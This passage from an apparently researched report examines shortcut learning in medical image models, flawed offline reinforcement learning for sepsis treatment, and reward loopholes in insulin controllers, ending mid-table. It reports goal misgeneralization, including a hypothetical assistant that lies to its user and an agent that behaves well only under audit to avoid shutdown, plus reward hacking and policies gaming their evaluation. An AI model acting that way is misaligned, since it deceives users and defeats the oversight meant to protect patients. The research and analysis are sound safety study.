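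The program that a real training run produces depends partly on chance and partly on which patterns networks learn most easily. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a bias in deep learning towards simple patterns, and a stamp in the corner of an image is a much simpler pattern than the many ways pneumonia can look.

### Pneumonia in 2018, COVID-19 in 2020

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known demonstration. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Zech and colleagues trained a type of network that was standard at the time on images from the first two, then tested it on new patients from all three. Its AUC was 0.931 at the first two hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana.

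The AUC of 0.931 was high in large part because pneumonia rates differed between the hospitals. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network correctly identified which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. The pneumonia network's AUC was 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients only and 0.733 among NIH patients only, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, and the Indiana result is in line with these. So the network probably hadn't become worse at reading lungs in Indiana, and the 0.931 had overstated how well it read them anywhere. The Indiana estimate is rough, because it rests on 39 cases of pneumonia. In two of the team's five comparisons, performance didn't fall significantly at the new hospital.

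A further experiment gives cleaner evidence because the team varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. Each training set had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. Strengthening the link between hospital and disease, with pneumonia in 9.9% of Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of NIH patients, raised the AUC to 0.899 at the training hospitals but lowered it to 0.641 in Indiana.

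Developing a model for a single hospital doesn't remove the risk. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, on 5,805 ward and 449 emergency test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues found out afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. They also noticed, only when they went through the images by hand, that the emergency images were archived with black and white reversed. This network was trained to identify the department, so its success shows that the cue was available, but not that the pneumonia network relied on it.

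In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams published programs that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained their own networks in the same way to see what such programs learned. The 408 positive images came from an online collection of figures from scientific papers and other websites, and the negative images came from the NIH. Any difference between the two collections, medical or not, therefore also separated the positive images from the negative ones. On X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Simpler models did no better, nor did networks trained on a second dataset whose positive and negative images came from the same Spanish region.

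X-rays carry small markers that show the patient's left or right side, and the style of these markers differed between the collections. The team then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. This shifted each prediction towards the label of the image the marker came from, by more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, apparently because the collections differed in how patients were positioned.

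DeGrave and colleagues found that testing a model at outside hospitals isn't enough to catch its reliance on the wrong cue. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at the outside hospitals as well as the original ones. If men are more likely to have COVID-19 in both places, a network that uses sex as a cue will score well in both.

Chest drains are a more worrying example. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung with air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a drain to let the air out. A network that detects drains could therefore pass tests at many hospitals. It would still miss patients who have just reached the emergency department and have no drain yet, and they are the ones who most need the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen,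 Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

### Audits of newer models

Today's models are larger, and many handle both text and images. Auditors have also become more careful about what counts as proof that a model relies on a cue. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a cue may exist in the data without the model using it, and that a model doesn't necessarily rely on the hospital's identity just because it can be recovered from the model's internal features. The best evidence comes from changing the cue and checking whether the model's answer changes.

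In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested four existing models using an image generator that adds one chosen abnormality to a real, normal X-ray. In all four, adding one abnormality also changed the scores for the others. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, altered the predicted chance of a hernia. Even in the model least affected overall, adding a lung mass raised the scores for other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models seem to have learned something like "this patient is generally ill". However, the edits were imperfect. An enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images meant to show some other abnormality, and in 92% of those meant to show fluid in the lungs, so part of the rise in heart scores was correct.

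The evidence about drains has become less clear. In MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text, Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The model was overconfident, and its confidence rose in the later layers in a way consistent with reliance on a drain. But software had produced some of the drain labels, and three of the five images the team checked by eye showed a drain but were labelled "no drain".

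Models that answer written questions about images can also take a shortcut by guessing from the question. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) gives the example "What disease is shown on the right lung?", which a model can answer with "pneumonia" regardless of the image because that answer is common. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems with public weights on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. One of them, LLaVA-Med-7B, said yes to every question it answered. A language model that received no images scored 55.3%, ahead of two systems that did receive them. On a set of questions where the abnormality was always present, the same language model scored 91.8%, but a program that always says yes would score 100%.

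The team also replaced each X-ray with one from another patient for whom the opposite answer was correct. Three multimodal systems clearly used the image, yet they changed only 48% to 54% of their previously correct answers. A comparison model that used only the image changed just 59.5%, so much of the failure must be ordinary misreading rather than an effect of the question's wording. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, where the systems scored between 50% and 73%. Larger commercial models may read X-rays better, although Lotfinia and colleagues cite work in which the most capable multimodal models answered questions about images they had not been given.

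*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for shortcuts that didn't require guessing them in advance. The team asked OpenFlamingo-4B, an open research model, to sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. For each of about 10,000 English words, they found the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to the word, and calculated how a small shift in that direction would change the probability of "abnormal". "Wiring" had one of the strongest effects. The images that best matched the word showed pacemaker wires and the leads of electrocardiogram (ECG) machines, which record the heartbeat. Both suggest that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. The team didn't confirm the result by adding or removing wires in the images.

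They did confirm a similar shortcut in skin images. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious spot with blue or purple ink before a biopsy. When the team added purple dots to artificial pictures of healthy skin, a related model gave a higher probability of cancer. When the prompt included a few worked examples, this effect persisted for dark skin but disappeared for light skin. Changing the prompt can therefore change which shortcuts a multimodal model uses, so an audit done with one prompt may not hold for another.

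These audits used research models and stored or artificial images, and none measured harm to patients. But harm seems most likely in an ordinary situation described in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), where developers train models to detect tuberculosis and pneumonia at large referral hospitals and then transfer them to district hospitals or mobile units with different equipment.

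### Is a shortcut a misgeneralised goal?

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) treats the agent that kept collecting keys after they had stopped being useful and the network that keeps detecting scanners as examples of the same kind of failure. It defines a model as misgeneralising its goal if the model still has the abilities the intended task needs, but its behaviour in new conditions fits a different task. The model doesn't need any inner representation of a goal. The paper lists the 2018 pneumonia network as an example, with "detect pneumonia" as the intended goal and "detect hospital" as the one it learned.

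The argument for treating the two cases as a single failure is that they share a cause. In both, the feedback was correct, but the training data fit more than one rule, and the rules gave different results only later. *Take Goodhart Seriously* adds that vastly more rules fit a finite sample than are right in general, so larger models and datasets won't remove every such failure.

It is harder to say whether a particular image reader meets the definition, because the definition includes a condition about abilities. Shah and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a little extra training would make it good at that task. If the scanner-only program never learned anything about lungs, it fails this condition, and its failure is one of capability. Some real models do meet the condition. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes an experiment in which a researcher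 filtered the hospital's identity out of the features of UNI, a model for tissue slides. The AUC for recognising the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, which shows that the features already held good information about the disease.

The argument for treating a classifier's wrong cue and an agent's wrong goal as separate failures is that a classifier returns a number and stops, without pursuing anything. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the pandemic to book restaurants for a user named Alice. When she later asks for a video call to avoid infection, it falsely tells her that she can't catch COVID-19 if she is vaccinated, so that she will go to the restaurant. An X-ray classifier that relies on signs of a portable scanner won't persuade nurses to use that scanner more often. Its search for ways to lower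 the loss took place during training and ended when the developers froze the software, whereas an agent that plans can keep finding new routes to the wrong goal.

The first argument is convincing about what causes these errors, and the second about how much harm they can do. A model that relies on a shortcut harms patients by misreading the images it is given, which doesn't require it to plan better or gain wider powers elsewhere in the hospital. The errors can still be severe. A model that detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs consistently fails patients whose collapsed lung is untreated, and it may do so with high confidence.

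### Finding and repairing the wrong cue

The same kind of test exposes wrong cues in classifiers and wrong goals in agents, as we would expect if the two failures have the same cause. The test has to separate the cue from the thing it stood for. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learns to run to the end. Shah and colleagues exposed this by moving the coin, much as DeGrave and colleagues exposed the COVID-19 networks by swapping markers. Classifiers are easier to test in one respect, because a fixed classifier gives the same answer to the same image whether or not it is being audited. A sufficiently capable agent with a wrong goal might behave well during an audit because it expects to be shut down otherwise.

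Similar changes to the training data also helped in both cases. The CoinRun agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level after the researchers varied the coin's position within just the last fifth of it. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays in which 95% of the patients were either men with the condition or women without it. Its AUC was 0.79 on the ordinary test set but 0.46, about the same as guessing, on a test set where the link between sex and the condition was reversed. Showing the network the rare combinations more often during training raised the AUC to 0.88 on the ordinary set and 0.84 on the reversed one.

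That repair only works if someone knows the cue and has recorded it. Hospitals record sex, but nobody had listed reversed colours as a possible problem at Mount Sinai. Some cues are invisible to people. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, look for these by training a second model to predict a patient characteristic, such as sex, and checking whether it relies on the same parts of the image as the diagnostic model. The auditor still has to name the characteristic first. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) includes a more open-ended approach, in which a language model inspects the features inside a pneumothorax classifier and rates each from 0 (a real sign of the disease) to 10 (a device or other irrelevant cue).

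Breaking the link between a cue and a diagnosis can also create a new fault. Cooke and colleagues added their edited images to a model's training data, which reduced its reliance on shortcuts and improved the AUC for five of six conditions in external testing. But each edited image had only one added abnormality, so the model learned to underrate a second abnormality when one was already present. Removing every trace of the scanner or hospital has a similar risk, because those traces sometimes contain legitimate information about how ill the patients are.

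Developers can also keep several models that all fit the training data and pass a case to a person when the models disagree. Shah and colleagues discuss this remedy for agents, and it suits image readers well because a radiologist is usually available. In the imagined hospital, the scanner-only and lungs-only programs disagree about 255 patients in 1,000 before the change. Once every patient is imaged on the portable scanner, they disagree about 535 in 1,000, and that increase would alert staff before anyone knew which program was at fault. The method works only if at least one model has learned to read lungs, and models trained on the same images may all have learned to rely on the scanner.

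## Treatment policies learned from hospital records

A treatment policy selects what to give a patient, whereas risk scores and image readers assess the patient. Most medical research on such policies uses offline reinforcement learning, in which the program learns only from records of what doctors gave and how their patients fared. The usual test case is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Besides treating the infection, doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Doctors often disagree about how much of each to give.

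Some policies learned this way have made recommendations that would alarm any doctor, such as leaving the sickest patients almost untreated. In most of the known cases, the reward was reasonable and the problem came from the records, so these cases are not examples of reward hacking.

### From records to a policy

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour steps and described the patient at each step with 47 features, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering program then grouped similar descriptions into a fixed number of *states*, 750 in the main tests. The researchers defined five dose levels for each of two drugs, one for no treatment and four for the quarters of the range that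 doctors had given, which made 25 possible actions. The reward was zero at every step until the last, when it was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if not.

The algorithm estimates a value for each action in each state:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\;\middle|\;s_t=s,\;a_t=a\right]$$

The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the expected discounted reward from taking that action and then following the best policy. The program estimates this value by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state, then working backwards from the deaths and survivals. The finished policy chooses the action with the highest value.

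Survival is a far better objective than next year's spending or a clotting time at the moment of testing. But the records provide less data about each treatment choice than their size suggests. With 750 states and 25 actions, there are 18,750 values to estimate, one for each combination of state and action. Patients stayed for an average of 13 steps, which gives about 250,000 decisions in total, or about 13 per value. Doctors also tend to treat similar patients similarly, so a few actions in each state account for most of the records and others have hardly any.

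### Minimal treatment for the sickest

Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very severe organ failure. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. Suppose 60% of the patients in one state die under aggressive treatment. Ignoring the discount, the value of that treatment is 40 − 60 = −20. If no doctor ever left such a patient untreated, the program has no data for estimating the value of no treatment. If that estimate started at zero, it is still zero, which is higher than −20. If one patient did go untreated and lived, the estimate may be close to 100.

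The policy leaves these patients untreated because it is based on a wrong prediction of what will happen to them. With a correct prediction, it would treat them, because each death carries a reward of −100. It therefore isn't exploiting a gap between the reward and what patients want.

A different fault appeared when the team let the program decide only whether to intubate (put a breathing tube into the windpipe). The policy intubated noticeably more often than doctors did, because it had learned to recognise patients who needed more care and intubation was the only care it could give. The overuse disappeared when the team added fluids and vasopressors to its possible actions. The 2016 heparin policy also had few possible actions, but in that case the limit protected patients.

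The policies were also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues grouped the patients into 100 states, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies matched the original on just 26% of treatment choices, so most of the original recommendations depended on an arbitrary starting point. With 200 states, agreement with the original fell to 14%.

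Doctors' decisions may vary too little for a program to learn much from them. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained models on 33,779 patients to predict how the severity of sepsis would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Models given the doses that doctors would administer in that time predicted about as well as models without them. Doses did vary, but apparently not in ways that made a measurable difference to the outcome. Park and colleagues allow that their models may have failed to use the dose information, so the result doesn't prove that there is nothing to learn from doctors' decisions.

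### Grading a policy without using it

Before anyone tries a new policy on patients, its developers want to know whether it beats the doctors. The common method is *importance sampling*, which reuses old patients but counts some more than others. The weight of a patient is

$$w=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_e$ is the new policy's probability of the action the doctor took and $\pi_b$ is the doctors' own. If the new policy always picks a single action, $\pi_e$ is 1 when the doctor did the same and 0 otherwise. One disagreement anywhere in the stay makes the product zero, and the patient drops out.

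Few patients pass this filter. If a policy matched the doctor at 60% of steps, and each match were independent, it would match all 13 steps of an average stay for about one patient in 770. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' test set counted towards the learned policy's grade, and their stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps.

The filter can also make a terrible policy look good. Under one version of the method, never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to outperform every other policy, including the doctors'. To evaluate that policy, the method keeps only patients who received neither treatment, and doctors had withheld both because those patients were less ill.

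A simpler check has the same weakness. Researchers plot patients' death rates against the gap between the dose they received and the dose the policy recommends. The learned policy produced a reassuring U-shaped curve, with the lowest death rate where the gap was zero. But a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone produced similar curves. This happened because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were so small on the scale of the graph that all three policies looked like giving no treatment.

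Simulating the learned policy in the model built from the records was no more reliable. It gave the policy a value of about 70, although saving every patient would be worth only about 50 at the usual length of stay, with later rewards discounted.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known sepsis policy appeared the same year, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used much the same design, with 750 states, 25 actions, four-hour steps and a reward if the patient was alive after 90 days. They trained the policy on 17,083 admissions and tested it on 79,073 more from 128 other hospitals. In the test data, the policy's estimated value was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors, and deaths were lowest among patients who had received the doses it recommended.

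Jeter, Josef and colleagues, including Shamim Nemati, who had led the 2016 work on heparin, disputed this in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They pointed to a graph in the original paper in which giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment, and asked how it could be better on average not to treat people with sepsis. They then built their own version, using one-hour steps and data from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. In the case they present, the patient's blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their policy advised no treatment.

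Jeter and colleagues attribute this partly to the grading. Patients who die despite good care count against the doctors, but they are dropped from the policy's grade if the policy would have treated them differently. Jeter and colleagues conclude that a policy can "game the system" by acting differently from the doctor in hard cases. They also blame the reward, which ignored blood pressure and so gave the program no direct information about what vasopressors are for. They object to the four-hour steps as well. If a patient's pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same step, the average may look normal, and the program's data then show a patient with normal pressure receiving a vasopressor.

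The original team replied in Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the score for giving no drugs was misleading because it rests on the healthiest patients. They denied that their policy benefited in the same way, since it gave more vasopressors than the doctors did. They said a critique using a different model and different patients can't show how their own model behaves, and that one patient proves little, especially one whose doctors had tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours. They had also limited the policy to actions that doctors took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' decisions matched the recommended action.

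That restriction is a sensible answer to the problem of untried treatments, but it leaves 237 states where at most 5% of decisions matched the recommendation. It also doesn't account for differences between patients within a state, where an action may be common because doctors use it for the healthier ones. The reply shows that the policy didn't score well by withholding drugs, but a policy can also be graded on an unrepresentative group for other reasons. The team trained 500 candidates and kept the one with the best cautious estimate of its value. If the estimate is biased, choosing the best of 500 favours the candidates that benefit most from the bias. Training never used that estimate, so Jeter and colleagues' charge of gaming could apply only to this selection.

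Both sides agreed that the system wasn't ready for patients. Komorowski and colleagues called it a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

### Four hazards

Some of the same researchers later examined the policy's safety directly in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They defined four choices that would usually be dangerous and counted how often doctors had made them. Pressures are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation.

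| Patient's condition | Hazardous choice | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 times |
| Mean blood pressure above 95 | The maximum dose of vasopressor | 2,986 of 118,869 times |
| Mean blood pressure and central venous pressure both low | No fluid | 356 of 661 times |
| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure, over 10 litres of fluid already retained | The maximum dose of fluid | 3,517 of 9,409 times |

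The doctors made a hazardous choice at 21,489 of 984,269 data points, and the AI Clinician would have made one at 20,079. The team then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous choice, a number they chose by trial and error. Its count fell to 18,929.

This is some evidence that the original policy was not wildly unsafe. It is weaker evidence that the penalty works, since about 94% of the hazardous choices remained. They may have remained because a single state can contain patients with quite different blood pressures, so the policy can't avoid the hazard for one patient without changing the treatment of the others. The hazards are also imperfect measures of harm. Doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and Festor and colleagues suggest that some did so deliberately.

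### Evidence from current patients

Old records are a poor guide to a policy's worth, so the next step is to test it on new patients. Imperial College London registered a study that would run the AI Clinician in real time in intensive care. According to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, senior doctors were to evaluate the system, and the planned 64 participants included both doctors and their patients. The study was due to finish in June 2023. The copy of the registry entry in AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, retrieved in June 2026, lists the study's status as unknown and the last update as February 2023. The study was observational and small, so even complete results would provide little evidence about survival.

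Newer sepsis policies still rely on old records. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* describes a system trained on more than 3,500 patients and checked on nearly 11,000 others. It reports that patients whose care matched the system's recommendations died less often. The same comparison made random doses and no treatment look better than they were in Gottesman and colleagues' data. The new system may still work, but this result can't show whether it does.

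*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reports that, in a simulated trial, policies trained on fixed time steps adapted poorly when decisions came at irregular intervals, as they do on a ward. Testing the policies on records with the same fixed steps couldn't reveal this weakness. In real use, a doctor would also decide whether to follow a policy's advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) observed 24 clinicians using the AI Clinician and found that they often accepted only parts of its advice.

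### A bonus for keeping patients stable

Jeter and colleagues wanted to reward good blood pressure during treatment. Komorowski and colleagues had deliberately left such a reward out. They wrote that trials had found no difference in deaths between blood-pressure targets, and that experienced clinicians often remind junior colleagues that "making the numbers look good" may not be the best treatment. Both groups had a point, because a reward given only at the end makes it hard to learn which of a dozen decisions mattered, but a reward at every step is a new proxy. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, reports that designers usually combine the two kinds of reward.

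In February 2026, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, described how such a combination can go wrong. Their example of a risky rule is a bonus of 1 whenever mean blood pressure is between 70 and 80. Suppose a policy earns 1 point for each hour a patient is stable and 10 points when the patient leaves intensive care. (Xu and colleagues use hourly steps and a discount of 0.99, but the 10 points are invented, and so is the assumption that the policy can affect when the patient leaves.) If the patient is stable throughout and leaves after $n$ hours, the total is

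$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}0.99^t+10\times0.99^n=100-90\times0.99^n$$

The total reward rises with every extra hour the patient stays. It is 29 for a patient who leaves after a day, 83 for one who leaves after a week, and 100 for one who never leaves. To make prompt discharge the better choice, the designers would have to set its reward above 100.

*Potential-based shaping* removes this incentive. The designers choose a function $\Phi$, the potential, that measures how well the patient is, and pay for changes in it instead of its level. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. Over a whole stay of $T$ steps, the sum is

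$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\bigr]+\gamma\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\bigr]+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})\bigr]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because each step adds a term that the next step subtracts. Only the beginning and the end remain. Let $\Phi$ be 10 while the patient is stable in intensive care and 0 after discharge. Each further stable hour now earns 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1 points, and the shaping adds up to −10 whenever the patient leaves.

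| Reward | Leaves after a day | Leaves after a week | Never leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge only | 7.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Discharge plus 1 per stable hour | 29.3 | 83.4 | 100 |
| Discharge plus shaping | −2.1 | −8.2 | −10 |

The first and last rows differ by exactly 10 throughout, so they rank the choices identically. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this kind never changes which policy is best. If improvements added points and declines subtracted none, a policy could raise its score by letting patients get worse and then rescuing them. Shaping also prevents this, because a decline subtracts as many points as the recovery adds, apart from the discount.

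The evidence that a stability bonus had this effect is indirect. Xu and colleagues compared reward functions for sepsis, ventilation and dialysis. The usual mixtures of final and step-by-step rewards tracked survival well, but did poorly on a measure of whether the reward goes to patients who improve efficiently for the doses they receive. The team concluded that a policy trained this way learns to collect bonuses by holding patients in a "safe but non-improving state". But that measure uses the histories of patients whom doctors treated, so it shows that the incentive exists, not that a trained policy acted on it. The team also cites lower estimated values for the policies trained on the mixtures. In ventilation the mixture scored −24.3, against about −18.7 for the team's own method, medR. In dialysis it scored −35.6, between the −34.7 and −39.5 of two versions of medR, and the uncertainty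 was far larger than the differences.

medR itself isn't pure shaping. It leaves death out of the reward, so the potential no longer just guides learning towards a separate goal and becomes the goal. It also subtracts a cost for each dose, to discourage overtreatment. A sample reward function for sepsis in the paper shows how easily this can go wrong. The potential there never exceeds 1, so better health can add at most 1 point over a whole stay. The lowest dose of one drug costs 0.0625 points an hour, which comes to 1.3 over a day after discounting. Taken literally, the formula makes it better to withhold a drug than to give it for a day, even if the drug would save the patient's life.

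Xu and colleagues trained their policies with a method that stays close to doctors' recorded choices, which should limit the harm from a flawed reward. They report that medR led to lower doses than older rewards did, and present this as a benefit. It might be, but a reward that undervalues treatment would also lead to lower doses.

### Three causes that look alike

A policy may withhold treatment from a dying patient for at least three reasons. The reward may be wrong, so that withholding treatment scores better. The records may contain too few untreated patients for the program to estimate reliably how they fare. Or the records may contain plenty of untreated patients who were healthier in ways the program's data doesn't capture, a problem called *confounding*. Only a wrong reward can produce reward hacking, because only then does the policy get a high reward while the patient does badly.

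Confounding is the easiest error to mistake for a discovery, because the numbers behind it can be large. Suppose the records put 200 patients in the same state, but 100 are gravely ill in a way that doctors can see at the bedside and the records don't capture. Treatment lowers the risk of death from 50% to 40% for the gravely ill and leaves it at 10% for the others. Doctors treat 90 of the gravely ill and 10 of the others.

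| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Gravely ill | 36 of 90 die | 5 of 10 die |
| Less ill | 1 of 10 dies | 9 of 90 die |
| All the program can see | 37 of 100 die | 14 of 100 die |

A program rewarded for survival will learn from hospital records to withhold a treatment that harms nobody and saves one in ten gravely ill patients. Ten times as many records would make its estimate of the treatment's effect more precise but would not correct the error.

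One way to find the cause of a harmful choice is to imagine that researchers knew the true result of every treatment for every patient. If a policy trained on those results would still make the harmful choice, the reward is at fault. If not, the records are at fault. More of the same records would eventually correct the error for a treatment that doctors use rarely, but not for one that they reserve for sicker patients.

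| Case | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Minimal treatment for the sickest (Gottesman and colleagues) | Missing data. Almost nobody that ill went untreated. |
| Too much intubation (the same work) | None of the three. The policy had no other treatment to offer. |
| 26% agreement between runs (the same work) | Mostly missing data. The records were too thin to settle the best action in each state. |
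| No treatment scores best, and bad policies produce U-shaped curves (the same work) | Confounding, in the grading. Untreated patients were healthier. |
| No treatment during low blood pressure (Jeter and colleagues) | Disputed, but probably the records. A death still cost the policy 100 points. |
| Hazardous doses from the AI Clinician (Festor and colleagues) | Unclear. Doctors made many of the same choices. |
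| Doses barely help to predict the course of sepsis (Park and colleagues) | Missing data, if the finding holds. Doctors' choices varied too little. |
| Policies fail when decisions come at irregular times (*The impact of temporal resampling*) | Missing data. Fixed steps had removed the irregular intervals. |
| A bonus for stability, and a dose penalty larger than any possible benefit (Xu and colleagues) | Wrong reward. |

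The sorting is rough because causes can combine. In Gottesman and colleagues' sickest patients, for instance, aggressive treatment has a low estimated value because the patients were so ill, and the missing data then make giving no treatment look better by comparison. A repair can also hide the cause. Festor and colleagues reduced hazardous choices by changing the reward, but a large enough penalty will discourage an action whatever made it attractive.

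The distinction matters most when developers improve the algorithm. A method that is more careful about rare treatments would have helped Gottesman and colleagues' sickest patients, because the reward already favoured keeping them alive. Under the stability bonus, a better algorithm would more reliably find the delay that raises the reward. Better data wouldn't help there either. A controller that doses patients directly collects data on the results of its own actions, but it could still exploit a wrong reward.

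## Automatic insulin dosing and the exploitation of a reward

People with type 1 diabetes can't make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they inject it or wear a pump that delivers it. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which causes chronic illness over years. Too much makes glucose fall quickly, and a severe fall can cause coma or death.

A program that controls an insulin pump is the most direct test of whether a medical system built for one task can exploit a flawed reward. The sepsis policies learned from records of what doctors had done, so gaps in those records could explain most of the policies' bad choices. An insulin controller can train in a simulator, where it can try any dose on a virtual patient and observe the result. If it still learns to give harmful doses, the reward is the most likely cause.

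### A reward with a fatal loophole

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) built the controller that most of this research uses. Every five minutes it receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, 48 of each, and chooses the next dose. Its input does not include when the patient eats. Fox and colleagues used a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which calculates how glucose moves through the body. They used 30 virtual patients, added meals at partly random times, and capped each dose at roughly the amount the patient would normally take for a meal.

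The reward at each step is the negative of a risk score for the current glucose level $b$, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL):

$$\text{risk}(b)=10\,\bigl[3.5506\,\bigl((\ln b)^{0.8353}-3.7932\bigr)\bigr]^2$$

(One constant and one bracket differ from those printed in the paper, but this version gives the values the paper reports.) The risk is 0 at about 139 mg/dL, 25 at both 70 and 280, and 56 at both 50 and 400. A fall from 70 to 50 adds as much risk as a rise from 280 to 400, which is sensible because danger increases much faster as glucose falls than as it rises.

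This is a careful measure of health, and as a reward it had a potentially lethal flaw. The reward is never positive, so a policy can stop losing points by ending the episode, and an episode ended when glucose reached an extreme level. Suppose a clumsy policy early in training runs at a steady risk of 20. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Fox and colleagues used, its total is −2,000. An overdose that ends the episode within an hour, at an average risk of 100 on the way down, scores about −1,140. (The risks in this example are invented.)

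Fox and colleagues foresaw the problem and subtracted 100,000 points from any episode in which glucose went below 10 or above 1,000. With this penalty, the overdose in the example scores about −90,000. When they later adapted trained policies to new patients, they dropped the penalty and added 100 to every reward, so that staying alive usually earned points. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* uses the same risk index in its diabetes simulations, with a similar penalty of 10,000 points.

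With the repaired reward, the controller's median risk was 4.24, compared with 8.34 for the conventional control algorithms, and the total time with low glucose fell from 4,610 simulated days to 6. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a good insulin controller when the reward is right, at least for virtual patients.

### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens when the reward is wrong. They used the glucose simulator and three other environments: road traffic, pandemic restrictions and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained policies on each, and scored the policies on the objective the reward was meant to represent.

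| Environment | Flaw in the reward | Did the true score fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
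| Pandemic | No account of political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

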